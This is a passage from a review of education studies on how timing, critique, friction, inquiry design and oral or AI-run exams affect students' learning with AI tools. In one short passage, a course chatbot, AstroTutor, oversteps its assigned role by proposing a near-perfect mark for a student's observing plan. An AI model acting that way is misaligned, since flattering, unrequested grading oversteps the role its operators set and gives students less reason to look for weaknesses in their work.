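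Singh and colleagues saw such harm in only about 17% of the hints from the on-demand group. They suggest that deferral increased the harm because it made students compare the two hints and revise. Deferral also made the harm easier to see, since only the deferred group left an earlier draft for comparison. Most of the harm was to how well the hint communicated, which matters more to the student receiving it than to the one learning to debug.

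More worryingly, students in both AI groups struggled to find the errors that GPT-4 missed. Most of these were difficult errors of logic, but most students with AI also missed that the code rounded its result to five decimal places, although the assignment said not to round. They may have relied too much on GPT-4, treating its hint as a complete list of errors. To confirm this, researchers would need to show that students without AI caught the same errors more often, but those students were poor at finding errors in general.

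The researchers used a simple prompt so that the quality of GPT-4's hints would vary. The 25 hints averaged 3.9 on the seven-point scale, and none got full marks. A current model would probably miss fewer errors and write less repetitive hints, so students' revisions would do less damage.

### Better work and better learning

The researchers scored only the final version of each hint, which the deferred group wrote after seeing GPT-4's hint, so the scores measure assisted performance. The drafts this group wrote alone in the second week could have been a better test of learning. If the first exercise had taught the deferred group more about debugging than it taught the students without AI, those drafts should have been better than the other group's hints.

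Singh and colleagues gave students a test at the end of the course, mostly on debugging. The group without AI averaged 5.70 out of 10, the on-demand group 4.75 and the deferred group 5.67. These differences could be due to chance. A printing mistake in the syllabus made some students think the test was optional, and only 62 took it. The researchers left out seven from the on-demand group to make the groups' earlier knowledge more similar, which left 55 students, only 15 of them in the deferred group. With so few students, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it was at least roughly 1.6 points. Two short exercises in a four-week course are unlikely to have such a large effect.

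Even if the averages were accurate, they would show only that deferral avoided a loss, because the deferred group did no better than students who wrote one hint with no AI. The result for GPT Tutor in Turkey was similar.

A student in the Carnegie Mellon proof course described the same distinction in an interview with Chen and colleagues. AI made the student more confident that a finished solution was correct, but not entirely more confident about new problems.

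The Michigan students' opinions of the exercise were also a poor guide to how well they had done. Those without AI were the most willing to do it again and valued it most as debugging practice, although nearly half of their hints identified no mistakes. The deferred group was somewhat less enthusiastic.

### Why trying first might help

Trying a problem first shows students how hard it is. A student who reads that the code uses the wrong column may feel the mistake was obvious, but one who has just spent ten minutes failing to find it knows it wasn't. Singh and colleagues cite work by Matthew Fisher and Daniel Oppenheimer on how outside help makes people overconfident.

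An attempt also gives students something to compare with the AI's answer. If a student has found two mistakes and the AI mentions only one, the student has a specific reason to check. Over time, such disagreements could teach students how far to trust the AI. But students can still side with the AI without good reason, as the student who deleted a correct fix did. Singh and colleagues didn't measure how much students trusted GPT-4, so these explanations remain untested in their course.

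The idea of making people decide before they see advice is older than ChatGPT. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements, and psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them with 199 people, recruited online, who received AI advice. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

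Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. On meals where the AI was wrong, 49% of people working without it identified the right ingredient to remove, compared with 8% of those who saw the suggestion immediately and 27% of those who got one of the three slower designs. The slower designs also reduced the share who followed the AI's wrong choice from 64% to 48%. So they prevented some over-reliance, but people would still have done much better on these meals without the AI.

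Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three slower designs, so their experiment supports interrupting people but doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting or clicking a button. This may help explain why Singh and colleagues' two AI groups did similarly well, because the on-demand group also had to click to see the AI's hint.

Across all meals, including those on which the AI was right, the slower designs didn't improve people's choices. People also tended to like and trust a design less if it led them to do better when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues warn that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy thinking hard, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, those people improved from 8% to 29% at identifying the right ingredient, and the others improved almost as much, from 9% to 26%. The gap was clearer for the complete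 task, which also required choosing the best replacement.

### AI early or late

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested the order more directly, with 393 people recruited online. Each participant played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused if the city dropped its lawsuits. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet, and wrote an essay justifying their decision. Depending on their group, they could use a GPT-4o chatbot in the first third of the time, in the last third, throughout, or not at all.

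| Average essay score | Early AI | AI throughout | Late AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about how reliable the documents were. People given 10 minutes did better if they had AI from the start, while those given 30 minutes did better if they started without it. This reversal was statistically significant, but none of the individual differences between the 30-minute groups was.

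Comparing early with late access is especially useful because both groups had the chatbot for the same length of time. When given 30 minutes in total, the early group had 20 minutes alone after losing the chatbot, but seems to have made little use of them. Its essays contained hardly any more arguments that the chatbot hadn't supplied than essays by people who had only 10 minutes in total. People who began alone added about two such arguments. Getting an answer early may have narrowed what people looked for, even after they lost the chatbot.

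Late access to AI didn't raise essay scores compared with no AI, but it made the essays more balanced. When people had 30 minutes, the number of arguments for and against the offer differed by an average of 3.4 with late AI and 4.4 with no AI. Eight of the 48 people in the late group had argued only against the offer before they could use the chatbot, and then added about two arguments in favour that the chatbot had also given.

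After the essay, people who had no AI could summarise about 3.0 of the seven documents from memory, compared with 2.6 for those who got AI late and 2.0 for those who had it throughout. Only the difference between no AI and AI throughout was statistically significant. Neither this study nor the Michigan course gave evidence that people learn more when AI is added after an attempt than when they work alone.

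When people had 10 minutes, those who got the chatbot late wrote the worst essays of all, because they had only about three minutes to use it and many couldn't do so effectively. Students who start an assignment an hour before the deadline may likewise get little from a design that makes them try first.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found the opposite of what they had predicted. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics textbook for a test without AI. Students who had a GPT-4 tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook. Those who had to read for 10 minutes before the tutor appeared scored 0.13 higher than the textbook-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers describe the difference between the two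 tutor groups as significant, but its p-value of 0.066 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

This is better evidence about learning than the essay scores or the hints, because students took the test unaided. However, the delayed group spent the first 10 minutes reading and produced no answer to compare with the AI's. The students also had no essay or code to hand over to the tutor, so early access carried less risk. The delayed group had the tutor for only 15 minutes, while the other group had it for 25. Students in the delayed group sent a burst of longer messages as soon as the tutor appeared, which Fischer and colleagues think disrupted their studying.

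Trying a problem before getting AI help may therefore be useful where just delaying that help isn't. Zhi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which AI explanations of maths problems raised test scores most when people had tried the problems first. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* adds that the participants were adults online, who couldn't ask GPT-4 for anything beyond the explanations it had written in advance. The result of Ates's trial of self-assessment before AI feedback is consistent with this, though the extra work may explain it. No experiment cited here compares an attempt with an equally long delay.

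In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), 90% of students on two courses said that the timing of AI use affects learning at least sometimes. The courses had taught them to reason first and consult AI afterwards, so their answers may only reflect that teaching.

### Critiquing AI output from the start

A teacher can also show the AI's answer at once and ask students to find what is wrong with it. Singh and several of the same colleagues tried this in *Bridging Learnersourcing and AI* (2023), where some students wrote a hint alone and others revised one from GPT-4. Singh and colleagues later concluded that students who revise AI hints can adopt the suggestions without using enough judgement of their own, which is why they tried delaying the AI's answer.

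They still see an advantage in critique because students could use the same habit with any chatbot. A special interface that slows students down may not change how they use ordinary ChatGPT. This is plausible, but it needs a test that follows students after the course.

*Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) describes three years of an introductory computing course that eventually gave students a structured process for using AI in their essays. The students reported high rates of checking and changing AI suggestions. Their most common reason for rejecting or changing one was to preserve their own ideas and voice, and another was that they had caught inaccurate or invented references. Only the second reason requires checking, because a student can reject a suggestion that doesn't fit the essay's argument without asking whether it is true. The course also assessed students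 on disclosing their AI use, which gave them a reason to report good habits. Using AI didn't predict their essay scores.

Teachers can judge students' critiques more easily if they plant errors, as researchers do to measure over-reliance. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students on a data science course first drafted a proposal for analysing data, then received eight AI suggestions for improving it, some deliberately flawed. The researchers checked 152 suggestions and found that 147 were as intended.

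Planted errors can also frustrate students. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 11 programming students find and fix three or four errors that an AI had inserted into its own code. The students rated their frustration at 73 out of 100, compared with 47 for students who received correct code. Six said the errors confused them. Others complained that the system's hints eventually gave them the corrections, so they didn't need to think.

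### Interfaces that slow students down

The error hunt was one of seven designs that Kazemitabaar and colleagues built to make students work with AI-generated code before using it. Another made students retype the code line by line, which one student called "extremely annoying". The researchers chose two designs for further testing. Lead-and-Reveal hid the code and asked students what each step should do before showing the line that did it. Trace-and-Predict showed the code and made students work out the values of its variables as it ran.

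The first study had 82 students, about 10 for each design. In the second, each of the 42 students used revised versions of the two designs and an ordinary interface that gave them the code immediately.

| | Unaided coding score, first study | Unaided coding score, second study | Minutes per task, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code given immediately | 31.5 | 57.6 | 7.8 |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 58.3 | 55.0 | 14.3 |
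| Trace-and-Predict | 54.1 | 64.3 | 20.9 |

None of the differences in scores was statistically significant. Lead-and-Reveal had the highest average score in the first study but the lowest of the three in the second, which suggests that its early lead was mostly luck. Kazemitabaar and colleagues still call it the most effective design, mainly because students' confidence after using it more closely matched their ability. But it took nearly twice as long as the ordinary interface, with no measurable gain in coding.

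*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports a more favourable result. People who used a standard chatbot got lower grades than those who used three interfaces designed to make them think more. However, some of the benefit may have come from having less to read. The new interfaces gave much shorter answers, usually one or two paragraphs, while the standard chatbot gave a single comprehensive answer that users found too detailed.

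Students also have to accept the friction. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers using AI to generate ideas, concludes that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. One participant, who had copied the AI's output word for word when nothing prevented it, rejected the added friction outright. One designer is weak evidence about students, but the case suggests that an optional "make me think" setting would attract mainly students who already think for themselves. The Michigan course avoided this problem by making the first attempt part of a graded exercise.

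## Investigations in which students question the AI and defend the result

An alternative to withholding the AI's answer is for the teacher to have the AI question students at each step of an investigation and leave every decision to them. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, Gousopoulos (2026) tested this design with 270 secondary pupils (average age 14.6). The pupils had to recommend how a community should respond to worsening climate impacts, weighing the science against cost, fairness and the interests of future generations.

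The investigation had seven steps. Pupils defined the problem and its causes, collected and analysed data, identified the people affected, proposed several responses, compared them on criteria such as cost and effectiveness, planned how to carry out the one they chose, and decided how to monitor the results and adjust the plan.

Ninety pupils did this with a chatbot. Its instructions were to ask for evidence and reasons, raise objections and viewpoints the pupil had missed, and prompt comparisons, but never to make the decision. If a pupil proposed a sea wall, for example, the chatbot might ask who would pay for it and how the town would know in ten years whether it had worked. Before starting, the pupils learned how to check the chatbot's claims against the sources provided, and why a fluent answer can be wrong.

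Another 90 pupils followed the same steps with help from a teacher and printed questions that matched the chatbot's as closely as possible. The remaining 90 covered the same content in ordinary lessons, with explanation, discussion and group work. All three groups had equal teaching time.

### How much the AI added

Every pupil filled in worksheets individually before and after the lessons, and raters scored each step from 1 to 4. The groups began with similar average totals, between 12.3 and 12.7 out of 28.

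| Average gain | Inquiry with AI | Inquiry without AI | Ordinary lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Collecting and analysing data | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Identifying the people affected | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Proposing responses | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Comparing responses | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Planning how to carry out the choice | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
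| Monitoring and adjusting | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Total | 5.99 | 4.63 | 2.59 |

The AI group gained 3.4 points more than the pupils in ordinary lessons. Inquiry without AI produced 2.0 of those points, or 60%. The AI added about 1.4 points, nearly half of them in the last two steps, where pupils had started weakest. It may have helped more in these steps than with defining the problem or collecting data because a chatbot can respond to each pupil's plan, while a printed question about monitoring is the same for everybody.

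Gousopoulos puts the AI's added benefit at 0.69 standard deviations, but calculates this from the spread of pupils' gains instead of the spread of their scores. The paper's statistics imply that starting scores had a standard deviation of about four points, which would make the added benefit about a third of a standard deviation. It may be even smaller, because the group without AI began 0.4 points ahead and the groups' final scores differed by only about one point.

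Gousopoulos also assigned whole classes to the groups, and 90 pupils fill only three or four classes, so one excellent teacher could account for much of a one-point difference. In 1,890 pairs of before-and-after ratings, not one rating fell, though some should have, if only because pupils have bad days and raters are inconsistent. The raters may have known which worksheets came second, since Gousopoulos doesn't report hiding this from them.

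### Whether pupils relied too much on the chatbot

Gousopoulos reports that none of the 90 pupils who used the chatbot met the threshold for over-reliance, but does not say what the threshold was. The study recorded how many messages each pupil sent (19.8 on average) and how many times each pupil checked a claim against the sources (8.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2). If the threshold was a minimum number of checks, the result depends on where Gousopoulos set it. Flagging pupils who made two checks or fewer would catch almost nobody, but flagging those who made five or fewer would probably catch about ten.

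The design also gave pupils little opportunity to over-rely on the chatbot. It didn't make decisions for them, they worked under supervision, and they had just learned to check its claims. These are good features of a lesson, but they make the result a poor guide to what the same pupils would do at home. The chatbot's claims also contained no planted errors, so the study can't show how many false claims the pupils accepted.

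Pupils who checked more claims gained more (r = 0.52). They may have been more motivated or better readers to begin with, and the analysis doesn't adjust for starting scores. The number of messages predicted gains almost as well (r = 0.50), so frequent checking may just have been a sign of hard work.

The pupils could use the chatbot only during lessons, which implies that they completed the final worksheets without it, although Gousopoulos doesn't say so directly. If they worked without it, the gains are in unaided performance, but the test came soon after the lessons. Gousopoulos planned a delayed test "where feasible" but reports no results from one.

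### A star, a chatbot and a good report

University projects often end in a single report, which makes it harder for a teacher to tell whose reasoning they are marking. In *Generative AI in Higher Education Laboratory Learning*, Tuveri and Riggio (2026) studied a master's course at the University of Cagliari in Italy. Students planned observations of a star whose brightness varies, analysed the images and wrote a group report for their exam. Seven students attended, and five used AstroTutor, a version of ChatGPT customised for the course. It could explain concepts, comment on plans and help with formulas and code, but it wasn't supposed to grade work or write reports.

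One student planning to observe the star V0536 Peg pasted the whole plan into AstroTutor and asked whether it was adequate and what to add. The plan already included two colour filters, exposure times, a minimum height above the horizon, and comparison and check stars. Astronomers measure a variable star against a nearby comparison star of steady brightness, and use a check star to confirm that the comparison star is steady. AstroTutor recommended that the student test this steadiness after the observation, justify the choice of comparison star by its colour, and explain how atmospheric blurring affected the measurements.

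The group's final report kept the main elements of the plan and included several of the kinds of justification that AstroTutor had asked for. It also contained a figure made with Google's Gemini. Students also asked AstroTutor for help with Python code, but Tuveri and Riggio don't link any of those requests to this report.

An examiner can't tell from a report who did the reasoning in it, even if the reasoning is good. In its report, the group wrote that it had used a check star to validate its comparison star. The student had planned this before consulting AstroTutor. AstroTutor then stressed it, and a teammate may have written the sentence. The report on another star, RV Ari, contained similar reasoning, but the chats show little sign of AI help with it.

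Tuveri and Riggio count a concept only when a student uses it to justify a decision about the investigation, so defining it correctly isn't enough. Airmass, for example, is the amount of air that starlight passes through, compared with light from directly overhead. A student could use it to justify not observing a star less than 30 degrees above the horizon, because the light would pass through more than twice as much air (1/sin 30° = 2) and arrive dimmer and more blurred.

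A chatbot can write that justification as easily as the definition, so the criterion is of limited use for marking a finished report. It is more useful for choosing questions to ask students in person. An examiner could say that the clouds will clear only once the star has sunk to 25 degrees, and ask whether the observation is still worth making.

AstroTutor also went beyond its intended role by suggesting a mark of 28 to 30 out of 30 for an observing plan it had reviewed. A student who believes a plan is nearly perfect has less reason to look for its weaknesses. Another reply presented a formula for brightness differences in a misleading way, which one student noticed because the lecturer had emphasised the correct form.

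Tuveri and Riggio had chats from only three students and did not measure learning, so their study can show how students can use AI in a project, but not whether using it makes them better or worse at astronomy.

### A rule that students must defend every claim

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a 13-week course at Lehigh University in the US on using AI to review research literature. The course's central rule, "verified engagement", requires students to be able to explain, justify and defend every claim they submit, whatever part AI played in producing it. A student who submits an AI-written claim that three trials agree, for instance, has to know what each trial measured and whether the results are comparable.

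For each weekly assignment, students submitted a log of their prompts, the AI's replies, their checks and the errors they found. They also applied a "deletion test" to passages drafted with AI, asking whether they could reconstruct the passage if the draft disappeared. Their final review included a methods section, written without AI-generated text, that explained how they had used and checked AI. Gogovi noticed that students who had let AI manage their work wrote vague or inaccurate methods sections. That could be a useful warning sign for teachers, but Gogovi doesn't say how often it occurred.

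The other evidence comes from 26 students who rated themselves before and after the course. Their average confidence in detecting false AI output rose from 2.9 to 4.1 out of 5. Ratings for crediting AI's contributions correctly rose from 2.1 to 4.1, as might be expected after a term of using the course's template for doing so. Confidence in reading complex papers rose only from 3.7 to 4.1, which could be due to chance. There was no comparison group, and nobody tested whether students had become better at catching errors. Learners can misjudge what AI has done for them, as pupils in the Turkish maths trial did.

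The course also enforced its rule less strictly than the wording suggests. Students mainly used class participation and peer review to show that they could defend their work, and didn't have to sit an individual oral exam. Their most common complaint was that the weekly assignments took too long.

### Oral defences

In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews*, Fowles, Falor and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter version in an introductory programming course at Utah State University. In autumn 2025, the 96 students could use AI freely for their assignments but had to discuss each one with a teaching assistant in a 15-minute interview. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment grade and the code for 30%. Students first explained the problem and their solution in plain English with the code hidden, then went through the code and ran it on test cases.

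The course used the same two supervised exams as in 2023 and 2024, when it had banned AI. Average scores on the first exam were about two percentage points higher than in either earlier year. On the second, they were level with 2023 and about two points above 2024. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the course improved understanding. The results do suggest that allowing AI together with interviews did no large harm.

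These results don't show that the interviews prevented harm that AI would otherwise have caused. Students pasted in 61% of the characters in their code in 2024, despite the ban, and 68% in 2025. If much of this text came from AI in both years, AI use rose only modestly. The course also replaced lectures with videos and classroom exercises when it introduced the interviews, which could have affected exam scores. Still, students spent about as long on the assignments as before, and 65% agreed that the interviews helped them avoid relying too much on AI.

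Students can prepare for an interview by studying code they couldn't have written. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) summarises an online workshop in July 2026 where about 70 computing educators discussed this problem. They recommended asking students to change or extend their code on the spot. One participant reported that students who had done their own work answered within 30 seconds, while the others spent ten minutes searching through their code. These are teachers' impressions, and nobody at the workshop measured how often such questions lead teachers to misjudge nervous students.

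An AI can also conduct the exam. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion describe a system that examined 247 students on an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. It asked each student three questions about specific lines of their own code and made the questions easier or harder depending on the answers. Students typed their replies and had up to 16 minutes. They could use AI to write the code, which counted for 25% of the grade, while the exam counted for 75%.

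Exam scores were unrelated to code quality (a correlation of −0.07) but moderately related to students' average grades across their degree (0.42). This would be expected if good code no longer showed that a student understood it. But students who write well in general may also score higher on typed exams, and an unreliable measure of code quality would also produce a weak correlation. Sarne and colleagues haven't yet compared the system's grades with those of human examiners.

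### What the defences cost

The Bar-Ilan students took 546 of these exams. The AI models cost at most $1.37 per exam on average, and staff would have needed about 146 hours to conduct the exams themselves. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) reports a similar saving on a smaller scale from an AI that held spoken exams at New York University's business school. Outside computing, *What I Learned from Giving 71 Oral Exams in 12 Days*, in Faculty Focus, describes a history teacher who examined students in half-hour slots.

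| Course | Students | Oral exams | Total examining time | Time per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Utah State | 96 | 15 minutes for each of 12 assignments | 288 hours | 3 hours |
| Operating systems, Bar-Ilan | 247 | 546 exams of up to 16 minutes, by AI | 146 hours | 35 minutes |
| Business school, New York | 36 | 22 minutes on average, by AI | 13 hours | 22 minutes |
| History | 71 | 30 minutes | 36 hours | 30 minutes |

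These totals are the number of exams multiplied by their length, and staff spend more time than that. Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which 21 staff gave 628 students two five-minute exams each. The exams themselves add up to about 105 hours, but staff spent about 180 hours on them. At Utah State, some interviews that should have lasted 15 minutes took more than an hour.

Using many examiners can also make questioning and grading uneven. About a third of the Utah State students who said what they disliked complained that some teaching assistants graded more harshly or asked harder questions than others. An AI examiner can apply the same instructions to everyone, but its grades still need checking. Sarne and colleagues report that the AI models that graded the New York exams were stricter than human graders and at first agreed poorly with each other. Even after a consultation step, only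 29% of their ratings matched exactly.

The workshop participants also warned that poor speaking skills can be mistaken for poor understanding in oral exams, especially when students are working in a second language or have a disability that affects communication. The Bar-Ilan system offered exams in Hebrew and English and gave some students extra time. Typing may also help students who need a moment to organise an explanation.

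### Process logs and AI-free checkpoints

Process logs are easier to collect than interviews. *AI Misuse in Education Is a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that revisions, insertions and deletions can help teachers see how much thinking went into a piece of work, but acknowledges that schools lack the software to track these changes across many courses.

Logs are easy to misread. The software at Utah State recorded that a student had pasted in a block of code, but not where the code came from. In a keystroke log, AI code that a student typed out by hand could also look like the student's own writing. Students can leave chats out of the logs they submit, or ask an AI to write a convincing account of how they worked. The teachers at the workshop generally used logs to prompt reflection and didn't trust them as evidence for a grade. A log could still help an examiner choose what to ask about,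 such as a paragraph that appeared all at once.

An AI-free checkpoint is a short supervised task that students do without AI during a course. Homework marks alone may hide who needs help. In the Carnegie Mellon proof course, average homework marks during the randomised period were between 95.8 and 100.5, whether or not students had the AI tools. Marks this high make it hard to tell which students can write a proof.

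*Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025) reports that 41 students in a Python course for data science averaged 89% on homework for which they could use AI, about 26 percentage points more than on a supervised exam without it. The paper calls this gap "AI inflation", though AI may account for only part of it, since homework and supervised exams also differ in other ways.

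*Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (Wang, 2026) describes a theory of computation course built around weekly closed-book tests, which replace the lectures. Students study with AI, which also helps write and mark the tests, subject to human approval, so the tests take less staff time. Weekly tests can show early on that a student's homework is better than their understanding. But a short test can't cover some parts of a long investigation, such as deciding which data to trust or abandoning a plan that isn't working.

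### An invented assignment

In this invented, untested assignment, a class of 30 students has three weeks to find out why buses on one local route run late. They have the bus company's arrival records, weather data and a school calendar.

| Step | The student does alone | The AI may | The teacher checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Writes a question and a first guess at the answer, on paper in class | Ask what evidence would prove the guess wrong | The original page, which the teacher keeps |
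| Data | Chooses the records and notes what they leave out | Explain column headings and suggest other sources | Two of the AI's claims, which the student has traced to a source |
| Plan | Decides what to compare and why | Question the plan, but not write one | The reason given for each comparison |
| Analysis | Predicts the result and calculates one figure by hand | Write and correct the code | A 20-minute task in class, without AI, on a small new set of records |
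| Conclusion | Writes the conclusion and its main weakness | Raise objections | A ten-minute interview |

Suppose the AI's code shows that buses are six minutes late on average when it rains and four minutes late when it's dry. The AI suggests that rain causes delays. A student who has learned about confounding, where a third factor explains an apparent link, looks at the time of day. Buses turn out to be seven minutes late at rush hour and two minutes late at other times, whatever the weather. But 80% of the journeys in the rain were at rush hour, compared with 40% of the dry ones. That explains both averages:

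- Rain: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6 minutes
- Dry: 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4 minutes

By Tuveri and Riggio's criterion, the student gets credit for deciding to compare rush-hour journeys only with other rush-hour journeys, not for defining confounding in the report. An AI could have suggested that comparison too, so in the interview the teacher asks what would follow if the late buses in the rain had mostly been on Fridays, or if the records left out cancelled buses and the company cancelled more of them in bad weather. The student has to say what to compare next and what result would change the conclusion.

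The finished report counts for 30% of the grade, as the code did at Utah State, and the checks count for the other 70%. The interviews take five hours, or nearly nine if they need as much extra staff time as the exams in the 628-student course. The first check is the easiest to get around, because a student who knows the topic in advance can get a question and a guess from a chatbot the night before and memorise them. The teacher therefore doesn't name the bus route or hand out the data until the lesson begins.
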